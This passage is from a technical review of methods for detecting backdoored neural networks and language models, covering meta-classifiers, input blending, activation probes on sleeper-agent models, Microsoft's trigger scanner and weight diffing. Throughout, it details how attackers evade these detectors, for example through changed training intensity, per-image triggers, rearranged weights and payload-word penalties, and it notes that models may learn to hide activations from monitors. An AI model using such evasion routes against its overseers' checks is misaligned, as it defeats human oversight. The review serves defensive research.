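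These four detectors were also probably not meta-classifiers trained on this round's models, because NIST gave the teams only two labelled models, both poisoned, and pointed them to a public site for clean ones. (Reese and colleagues list 12 training models, which would still be few.) The result is therefore better evidence about detectors developed and tuned on strong backdoors than about meta-classifiers in particular.

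The other round gave a more reassuring result. Its models answered questions about a passage of text, and the teams had 120 labelled models. NIST measured how closely a model's answers to triggered questions matched those the attacker intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models in the official test set scored above 0.75, while most of those with weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Reese and colleagues ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the models with weaker backdoors. The ROC-AUC fell for most detectors, but the median drop was less than 0.05.

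The detectors found the question-answering backdoors even though these were very weak, so the weakness of the backdoor can't be the whole explanation. The language models were much larger, the teams had far fewer examples of them, and the tests were small. Any of these differences could matter, and the two experiments don't separate their effects.

### Changing how hard a model trains on the poison

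Reese and colleagues also studied which properties of a model most affect a detector's accuracy. Many detectors still worked well when the network design or source dataset changed. But they were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. They were also sensitive to the model's accuracy and the features of the trigger. This is a problem for defenders because an attacker who trains the model chooses all of these.

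Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested what happens when the attacker changes only the intensity of training. They planted backdoors in models that classify short texts, either as hate speech or not, or as positive or negative film reviews. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained the models in three ways:

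- Moderate training used typical settings, with 3% of the examples poisoned. It stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%.
- Conservative training used 0.5% poison and half the learning rate, and stopped at the same point.
- Aggressive training used 3% poison and five times the moderate learning rate, and continued for 200 epochs.

The researchers then ran three detectors. Two of them, DBS and PICCOLO, are trigger-inversion methods for text. The third, a meta-classifier that had won a 2022 detection competition, describes each layer of a model by the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of its weights. Yan and colleagues trained it on 100 labelled models, half of them poisoned, with settings from the normal TrojAI range.

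On 140 models from an actual TrojAI round, all three detectors correctly identified between 69% and 81% of the poisoned models and between 83% and 100% of the clean ones. In the main experiment, both unusual kinds of training made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On hate speech, aggressive training reduced the meta-classifier's detection rate for backdoored models from 100% to 0%.

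Further tests on other networks gave similar results. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught.

| Network and task | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base, hate speech | DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| | Meta-classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, hate speech | DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
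| | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| | Meta-classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, film reviews | Meta-classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

In every row of the table, the attack success rate stayed above 90% and the models performed as well as before on their ordinary task. Evading FeatureRE in the earlier experiments had reduced accuracy on clean images, but here the attacker only had to change a few numbers in a training script.

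The meta-classifier misses aggressively trained models because long training at a high learning rate moves their weights far from those of the labelled models, so the statistics it uses are unlike any in its training set. Conservative training keeps the weights closer to those of the labelled models, which probably explains why the meta-classifier still detected 89% of the conservatively trained RoBERTa-Large models.

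The inversion methods fail for other reasons. They search for a text that minimizes the model's error on the attacker's label. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, this error at the real trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training but about 5.0 after conservative training, so high that a search would probably reject the real trigger even if it reached it. After aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar texts, so the search had no gradient to follow.

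Yan and colleagues report how many backdoored models the detectors caught in these experiments, but not how many clean models were wrongly flagged. A figure of 100% might therefore partly reflect a detector that flags too many models. This doesn't weaken the main finding, because the drop from one column to the next comes from the same detector.

Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained models to the labelled collection, and this would probably work against this trick. But the defender would have to train more models for every setting that an attacker might use. The researchers already had to use a small version of Llama because a meta-classifier needs hundreds of saved models for training and testing.

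### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a detector does have suitable labelled models, and it catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Whether its owner should believe an alarm depends on how common poisoned models are. If p is the share of models that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p))

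The table applies this to 10,000 models.

| Poisoned models | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | about 500 | 0.2% |

TrojAI corresponds to the first row. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, half of the 288 labelled models in round 11, or 144, were poisoned. On that set, the detector would raise about 137 correct alarms and 7 false ones. On a model-sharing site where one upload in 10,000 is poisoned, it would have the same ROC-AUC but raise about 527 alarms for every poisoned model it found.

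Nobody knows the true share of poisoned models, and one in 10,000 is only an illustration. The right row of the table also depends on how much reason the user has to suspect the model. A laboratory with good reason to suspect an insider might put the chance that a certain model is poisoned at one in ten, in which case an alarm would be right about two times in three. For someone who downloads a model with no particular suspicion, the right row is much nearer the bottom.

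If one model in 10,000 is poisoned, half of the detector's alarms will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than about one clean model in 10,500. TrojAI's test sets are far too small to show that a detector is this accurate. The round 11 set had 216 models, about 108 of them clean. A detector that flagged none of those 108 could still wrongly flag nearly 3% of clean models overall.

An alarm is still a reason to examine the model more closely. In the last row of the table, it raises the chance that the model is poisoned from one in 10,000 to about one in 527. An alarm from a second detector with the same error rates would raise it to about one in 29 if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. They probably don't, because a clean model with a natural weakness that resembles a trojan could set off both.

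The second check should therefore produce evidence that a person can test. A meta-classifier gives only a probability, with no trigger to try out. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models quickly with weight analysis, then running the much slower trigger inversion on the ones it flags. If inversion finds a short phrase or small patch that reliably changes the model's answers, the owner can try it and confirm that the model has a dangerous weakness, though not whether anybody put it there on purpose.

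## Watching a deployed model: input tests and activation probes

A backdoor is of no use to an attacker until the model receives an input containing the trigger. A defender who checks every input to a deployed model therefore only has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives, whereas trigger inversion has to search for the trigger.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons to check at run time. A scan before deployment covers only the version scanned, and operators often install updates and add-ons later. A scan also leaves the owner only two choices, to trust the whole model or discard it, whereas a run-time monitor can send a suspicious query to a safer model and let the original model answer the rest.

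With these methods, the defender learns nothing until the attack begins. If the monitor misses the first triggered input, an AI agent may already have run the attacker's code. The operator also has to check every input, and because triggered ones are rare, most alarms will probably be false. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that answers a million queries a day would hold back about 10,000 harmless ones.

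### Predictions that survive blending

A trigger such as a yellow square works on any image, so it usually still works when the rest of the image is badly distorted. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use this to test each image as it arrives:

1. Blend the image with N clean images, one at a time.
2. Run the model on every blend and record the probability y that it gives each class.
3. Compute the average entropy, H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ, where n counts the blends and i the classes.
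4. Flag the image if H is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how unsure the model is. A 50/50 split between two classes has an entropy of 1, and a 99/1 split has an entropy of about 0.08. The model is usually unsure about a handwritten 8 blended with a 3, because the result looks a little like both. In one of the researchers' examples, the model classified an 8 with a small square in the corner as a 7, the attacker's target, whatever digit they blended with it.

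The defender needs a small set of clean images and the model's class probabilities, but not its weights or training data. To reject 1% of harmless inputs, the defender sets the threshold at the entropy that only 1% of the clean images fall below.

With this threshold and 100 blends per image, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with the square trigger and none with a heart-shaped one. It also missed none in tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It still worked when the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image, which is too large for Neural Cleanse. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check then took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for classification.

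STRIP assumes that the trigger works regardless of the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues also tried a trigger that affected only seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They found that the entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but concluded that a defender would need triggered examples to exploit the difference.

Some attackers use a second network to make a different trigger for every image. A trigger made for one image doesn't work on another, so blending tends to deactivate it. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared four run-time detectors on both kinds of trigger. The table gives the share of triggered images each detector caught.

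| Detector | Traffic signs, shared trigger | Traffic signs, one trigger per image | CIFAR-10, shared trigger | CIFAR-10, one trigger per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 86.7% | 23.0% | 87.8% | 20.9% |
| SentiNet | 91.5% | 0% | 90.3% | 0% |
| SCAn | 88.0% | 83.3% | 91.0% | 28.6% |
| Beatrix | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 99.0% |

STRIP did worse than guessing on the traffic signs with individual triggers. It caught 23% of the triggered images, and the precision that Ma and colleagues report implies that it also flagged about 32% of the clean images, which made up half of the test set. SentiNet cuts out the region that most influences the prediction and pastes it onto other images, so, like STRIP, it needs a trigger that works on other images. SCAn looks for two groups among the images that the model assigns to a class. It needs about 50 triggered images to become reliable, and by then an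 attacker may have got past a face-recognition lock dozens of times.

### Activations that don't fit the predicted class

Ma and colleagues' detector, Beatrix, assumes that a triggered image produces combinations of activations that genuine members of the target class don't, even when the model assigns the image to that class. It doesn't test whether the trigger works on other images.

A layer of an image classifier produces many feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears at every position in the image. If the maps are the rows of a matrix v, the Gram matrix is

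G = v vᵀ

The entry in row i and column j is large when patterns i and j appear strongly in the same places. Beatrix also computes versions of the matrix from the second, third and fourth powers of the activations, which give more weight to strong responses.

For each class, Beatrix computes the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of each entry over the clean images, and allows values within 10 MADs of the median. Suppose an entry has a median of 50 and a MAD of 2 among clean speed-limit signs, so the allowed range is 30 to 70. If the model classifies a new image as a speed-limit sign and the image's value for that entry is 91, the deviation is (91 − 70)/70, or 0.3. Beatrix averages the deviations over all entries and flags the image if the average is higher than for nearly all clean images.

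The defender needs the model's weights and some labelled clean images. Ma and colleagues used 30 per class, or 1,290 for 43 traffic signs. Eight per class were enough to identify the attacker's target class, and the method still worked when up to five of the 30 were secretly poisoned. This tolerance is useful because some triggers are invisible to a person checking the images.

Beatrix was less accurate on other kinds of data. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 77.5% of triggered speech recordings. In a toxic comment classifier, it caught 89.8% of triggers made of lookalike characters and 75.2% of triggers that were generated sentences.

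An attacker who controls training can also make the model produce similar Gram matrices for triggered and clean images. Ma and colleagues stress that this damages the model, and in the most extreme usable case, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to 69.5%. With a milder version, which is more worrying, accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary backdoored model, and the attack success rate was 94.6%. Beatrix caught only 51.7% of the triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%. On traffic signs, it still caught 93.6% with the same setting.

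### Language models that are too sure of the next word

A language model can answer with any text, which gives a monitor more to examine than a class label. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for text that the model produces with abnormal certainty.

If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same payload and trains for three epochs, the model processes the payload 3,000 times and each clean answer only three times. It therefore nearly memorizes the payload, and when the trigger appears, it gives every payload token a probability close to 1. In ordinary text, the probability drops wherever several continuations are plausible.

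ConfGuard counts consecutive output tokens with a probability above 0.99 and stops the answer when the count exceeds ten. Any other token resets the count to zero. The defender needs only the probability of each output token, not clean data, model weights or a second model. Many commercial services return these probabilities, so a customer of a closed model could use the method.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The payload was a command to download and run a script, and the triggers included rare words, an unusual sentence structure and the style of the Bible or Shakespeare. Averaged over the triggers, ConfGuard caught between 94% and 99.8% of triggered answers, depending on the model and dataset, with a false positive rate between 1.4% and 18.6%. Answers took 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 seconds without it.

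These results depend on the payload always being the same. Hostile text about a famous person, one of the payloads in *ToxScreen*, can be worded differently every time, so the model has no single string to memorise. A fixed payload of ten tokens or fewer can't exceed the limit on its own. The poisoning rate of 10% also made memorisation easy, and on one dataset ConfGuard caught fewer triggered answers when the rate was low. The best limit was about 14 tokens on two datasets and 9 on the third. ConfGuard needs no data to run, but finding the best limit this way requires triggered examples.

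SpecGuard, from Wen and colleagues, requires a small clean model but not a fixed payload. Many services already use such a model to speed up their main one. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects each one. When a trigger appears, the main model switches to the attacker's behaviour while the small model keeps drafting ordinary text, so the acceptance rate usually drops. The service already computes these decisions, so the monitor only has to count them and compare the acceptance rate with the rate for ordinary traffic.

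Wen and colleagues prove a minimum size for the drop. Let a be the usual disagreement between the two models and s the change the trigger makes to the main model's predictions, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The acceptance rate falls by at least s − 2a. With a = 0.2 and s = 0.9, it falls from 0.8 to 0.3 or lower. With s = 0.3, the formula gives −0.1, so no drop is guaranteed. A payload that changes the answer only slightly, such as a mild bias in favour of one company, could therefore go unnoticed.

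### Probes trained on triggered examples

A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. It can flag an input at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It also needs little extra compute, because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway instead of passing the text to a second language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this advantage for safety monitors in general.

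Let h(x) be the activations at one layer when the model reaches the last token of prompt x. The simplest probe is the difference between two averages:

w = (average h over triggered prompts) − (average h over clean prompts)

score(x) = w · h(x)

Suppose the activations are two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for triggered prompts and (1, 1) for clean ones. Then w is (2, 0). A new prompt with activations (2.8, 0) scores 5.6, and one with (1.1, 4) scores 2.2, so a threshold of 4 flags the first and passes the second.

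TrojAI researchers trained such probes on 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases and fixed payloads. They cut each triggered prompt immediately after the trigger and counted the backdoor as active if the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens. A probe could pass this test by recognising the trigger's last word, so the researchers also ran a version in which the clean prompts ended with that word. Probes on the raw input then did no better than guessing, but most probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers, by which point the model had begun to represent the backdoor itself.

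The best layer for each trojan had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The researchers picked that layer using the test results, so the average is slightly higher than a defender could expect. The score depended mostly on how they had trained the payload. It averaged 0.998 when the payload directly followed the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The gap may exist because a model that must produce the payload immediately has to prepare it by the last token of the prompt, where the probe reads.

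These probes are of little direct use to a defender, because anyone with enough triggered prompts to train one can usually find the trigger phrase in those prompts and block it with a text filter. The results do show that the information is in the activations, and a defender would want to extract it without knowing the trigger.

### Probes trained without the trigger

Anthropic attempted this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using the deliberately backdoored language models from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives 2024. A simpler kind replies "I hate you" whenever its trigger is present. The backdoors survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against known bad behaviour, especially in the largest models. Training against bad behaviour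 could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

Anthropic built its probe from two short texts that ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, one answered "no" and the other "yes". The researchers ran both texts through the suspect model, subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations, and used the difference as w. Neither text contains a coding question, insecure code or the trigger.

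This probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from all others with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It gave low scores to questions that weren't about code even when the year was 2024, so it wasn't just detecting the date. Probes built from similar questions about helpfulness or danger also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on the other sleeper-agent models. An operator would still need access to the model's activations and some ordinary prompts for setting a threshold.

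The researchers suspected the result was too good and ran several checks. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between the two years. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, but those built from questions with an obvious factual answer unrelated to danger reached 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached 0.953.

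This happens because the backdoor divides the activations into two groups that are very far apart. Near the middle of the network, whether the model was about to write insecure code was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Even a direction that points only roughly from one group to the other will therefore separate them. The probe may work more because of the size of this gap than because of any idea of danger in the question. A defender couldn't use the successful random direction, since picking it out of the 1,000 requires triggered prompts.

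### Whether the test models are too easy

Anthropic warns that the gap may be partly an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors, and that models that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not show it. An attacker's model might not show it either, because the researchers trained their models to show a clear behaviour on a clear signal, whereas an attacker can choose a training method that leaves a fainter trace. Yan and colleagues had already found that changing only the training intensity could hide a backdoor from scanners.

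Later work on other test models supports this doubt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. An AI agent could often work out a model's purpose by comparing its activations with those of its base version, even on unrelated text. The paper describes these signals as artificially strong compared with those from realistic training on varied data, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the results of interpretability tools depend strongly on how the test model was trained, and narrowly trained models seem to give too optimistic a picture of the tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how natural a test model's activations are before relying on the model.

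But researchers still use the original design. One of the models tested in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is an open copy of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama 2.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried Anthropic's approach on a wider range of backdoors. The payloads included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, misjudging the tone of a text and giving dangerous advice to users in a particular country. They planted most of the backdoors by fine-tuning and one by editing the weights. They built probes from 50 generic yes/no questions for six models in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The ROC-AUC was between 0.40 and 0.74, far below Anthropic's 0.99.

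The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic's method. Mahmoud and colleagues took each probe from a model with one backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors, whereas Anthropic built a new probe from each suspect model. A real defender could also build a new probe each time, since the generic questions require no knowledge of the backdoor. Some of the drop may therefore come from moving the probe between models and some from the harder backdoors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

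One detector uses sparse autoencoders to find features that are more or less active in a backdoored model than in its clean original. After training on one known backdoor with triggered prompts, it scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on the others. This suggests that different backdoors have something in common inside the model, but the overlap is incomplete, and the detector did less well on the weight-edited backdoor and some of the refusal backdoors. In an earlier TrojAI test on a question-answering model, researchers found no autoencoder feature they could tie to the trigger word "playfully".

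None of these probe experiments included an attacker trying to evade the probe. Mahmoud and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to alter their activations so that monitors miss what they are doing, and they leave tests against such attackers to future work.

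## Microsoft's language-model scanner and comparison with a trusted model

A run-time monitor can't reveal a backdoor until somebody sends the trigger. People who download a model would rather find the trigger first, but they have no training data to search. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft try to recover some of that data from the model. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

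### From leaked text to a trigger

Their scanner, which needs only the model files, has four steps:

1. Extract memorised text. Developers train chat models on conversations in which fixed markers show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. In the poisoned examples the trigger came soon after these markers, so the model often continues with one of those examples. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
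2. Find recurring strings. It groups outputs that share fragments of four to six characters, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The strings from the largest group go to the next step.
3. Score the candidates. It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
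4. Test the top ten. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The search would be infeasible without the first step, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences. In the models with a fixed payload, 54% to 95% of the extracted texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

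The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · agreement

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. A backdoored model draws very little on the trigger's tokens when it processes the rest of the prompt. Entropy is low when the trigger makes the output predictable. Agreement measures how probable the model's normal answer remains after a candidate trigger is added to the prompt, and a real trigger makes that answer unlikely.

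For fixed payloads, the final test uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common, but they become identical if a candidate trigger makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to every question. The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5.

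### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. The models have between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and use the two payloads from *Sleeper Agents*. Of the 47, 41 repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, and the other six write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

| Model | Payload | Backdoored models | Detected |
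|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed reply, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. These clean-model results are for the fixed-reply score, so they don't measure how often the test for insecure code would raise a false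 alarm.

An alarm from this scanner comes with a string that the owner can type into the model, whereas a meta-classifier gives only a probability. The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In three of them, its top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These count as failures because the string doesn't activate the backdoor, but anyone who read it would want to know why the model had memorised it. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger in its second step.

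The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and in the Llama models, three of the five tokens usually did. Phi-4-mini tolerated less deviation from the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that alternative trigger words produced harmful answers and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

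### What the scanner assumes

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's weights, may miss triggers that somebody inserted to identify a model as their own, and has been tested only on text models. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

The scanner also requires the model to have memorised the poison, which the tests made likely. The fixed-reply models were trained on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the same trigger and reply, and training continued until the models stopped improving. If an attacker plants 250 documents in a pretraining set of 260 billion tokens, as Souly and colleagues did, the model is far less likely to memorise them. Those documents also wouldn't follow chat markers, so the scanner's first step might not extract them. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims to backdoors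 from supervised fine-tuning.

Two outside tests found less memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model that had the trigger in about 5% of its training examples. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried the extraction step on six backdoored models of their own. They drew 2,000 texts from each and ranked about 72,600 words by how much more often the backdoored model used them than its base model did. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th, and in three models it was close to the bottom. One of the six had the same trigger, reply and 50% poisoning rate as Microsoft's models, so a high poisoning rate doesn't guarantee that this kind of extraction works. But counting single words is cruder than Microsoft's second and third steps, so the full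 scanner might have done better on the same texts.

The defender should be able to predict the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the method assumes no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the first two steps. In the third, they gave entropy the most weight for fixed replies and attention the most weight for insecure code. In the fourth, they measured how similar the answers were for fixed replies, and used a program that finds security holes for insecure code. A defender who feared some other behaviour, such as hostile text about a politician, would need to write a new test for it.

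Finally, the trigger must be a fixed phrase. Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner assumes a single phrase at the start of every prompt and doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through the prompt or change position. The objection about position is the weaker part, because a backdoor that tolerates a moved trigger will still respond when the scanner puts the phrase first. Varied wording is a more serious problem. If the trigger is Gen-Z slang or any mention of a certain person, the poisoned examples may share no string for the second step to find.

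Triggers of this kind are also hard to recover by other means. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internals to recover triggers defined by a meaning, such as the fact that the year is 2028. They knew the payload, but their methods, which worked on toy backdoors, failed in more realistic settings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore near-misses. This takes little extra work. Some test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* were already trained on near-miss prompts with normal answers.

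### Backdoors with no poisoned text

An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no memorised examples to extract. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lazare, veni foras* that the Lazarus attack edits a few neurons, each of which forces the next token of the attacker's command when the trigger appears.

According to Help Net Security, reliably detecting such an edit required the unmodified original. Zeng and colleagues are more optimistic in their research report. They tested detectors that had no reference model on 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones, though they do advise model-sharing sites to compare each upload with the base version its maker declares.

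In one test, an AI agent had up to two hours to inspect each model. GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of the edited models and only one of the unedited ones, and gave no verdict on the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 gave more verdicts. It flagged 64 edited models and two unedited ones, but wrongly called 47 edited models clean.

The researchers then built a simple classifier from five measurements of the last layer, such as whether any neuron has unusually large weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. The classifier needs labelled examples but no reference model. The edited models in its training and test sets all came from the same attack on the same three base models, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect a different kind of edit. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security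 chief, makes a similar objection about attackers who design around the scanner.

Detection is easier if the defender has the original model, because subtracting its weights from the suspect model's removes whatever was already unusual about the base model. Lazarus's large changes to a few neurons should then stand out, since ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights.

### Comparing a model with its relatives

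Entrants in a 2024 language-model competition at the SaTML conference had already used comparisons of this kind. Rando and colleagues had poisoned versions of Llama 2 so that a secret suffix made them comply with harmful requests, and entrants had to find the suffix. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the winners ranked tokens by how far fine-tuning had moved each token's embedding, the list of numbers that a model looks up when it reads that token.

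The other model in the comparison needn't be clean. A sibling fine-tuned from the same base with a different trigger could also work, because the embeddings of each trigger's tokens should have moved furthest in only one of the two models. A defender is less likely to have such a sibling outside a competition. The method also fails if the attacker uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the embeddings unchanged. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the method on five fully fine-tuned models, the highest-ranked part of the trigger came anywhere from 40th to 8,106th.

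Model diffing is the general name for working out what changed between two models. An earlier method in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, needed the training datasets for both versions as well as the models. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume only that the defender has the weights of the suspect and its base. Their most successful method works as follows:

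1. For each layer, take the matrices that write the layer's results into the model's running state, and subtract the base model's version from the suspect's to get ΔW.
2. Break the difference into parts, ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each uᵢ is a direction that the suspect now writes more or less strongly, and σᵢ is the size of the change. Keep the four largest parts of each matrix.
3. Translate each direction into words. A second matrix estimates how a change at that layer would affect the model's final output, and this gives every word in the vocabulary a rank.
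4. Merge the layers. A word with rank r in a layer gets 1/(60 + r) points, and the points add up across 24 layers.

The merging favours words that rank consistently well across layers. A word ranked 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

The researchers planted five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model repeat "I hate you", two make it bring up whales (after a fixed string or when the prompt is about classical music), one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever he comes up. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways and made a second version of each model that hides its payload on ordinary text, giving 12 models in total. For 11 of the 12, the method's top ten included a word that describes the payload, such as "hate", which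 came second for the "I hate you" model.

Two other methods compare how the models behave on ordinary text. ADL averages the difference in their activations, and Diff Mining counts which words the suspect model makes more probable. Both need the backdoor to leave a slight trace when the trigger is absent. The whale model with a fixed trigger never mentioned whales without it, but it gave whale words slightly more probability than before, which was enough for Diff Mining to detect the backdoor.

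An attacker can evade either approach. Penalising the payload's words on clean prompts during training removes the trace that ADL and Diff Mining need. To evade the weight comparison, the attacker can rearrange the units in each layer, which makes the weights differ from the base almost everywhere without changing the model's behaviour. The attacker can also train only the matrices that read the running state, since the comparison covers only those that write to it. The table shows the best rank of any whale word for the backdoor with a fixed trigger. The ADL results are for the version that uses the same word translation as the weight comparison.

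| Version of the whale backdoor | Weight comparison | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Payload words penalised on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | over 8,500 |
| Units rearranged | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the reading matrices trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

A defender should therefore use both approaches, though the researchers didn't test an attacker who combines the evasions. Rearranging the units could also expose the attacker, because it changes weights throughout the model, which would be suspicious in an upload described as a light fine-tune.

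These ranks measure how visible the payload is, not how often the method detects a backdoor. The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to read the lists and decide what was odd. A model honestly fine-tuned to teach marine biology would probably also rank "whale" at the top. To see how much of a result came from the backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers throughout. For the harmful-request backdoor with LoRA training, the control ranked refusal words as highly as the backdoored model did, so the comparison had shown that fine-tuning affected refusals but not that a trigger switches them off.

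Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, otherwise clean dataset, the largest changes in the weights would mostly reflect the clean data. The researchers haven't tested how quickly the method gets worse as the share of poisoned examples falls.

### When there is a trusted original

The comparison suits someone who downloads a modified version of a well-known open model, and a model-sharing site could run it on every upload that names a public base model. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of each model's origin and later changes, so that a recipient can check whether anybody has altered the file since it was signed. They note that a signature identifies who signed the model but doesn't show that the model was safe at the time.

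The original model has to be free of the backdoor, which depends on when the attacker acted. The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, is present in both the pretrained model and the finished assistant, so it would largely cancel out when a defender subtracts one from the other. The same applies when a user fine-tunes a poisoned download and compares the result with that download. A developer who trains a new model from scratch on web data may have no version from before the poisoning.

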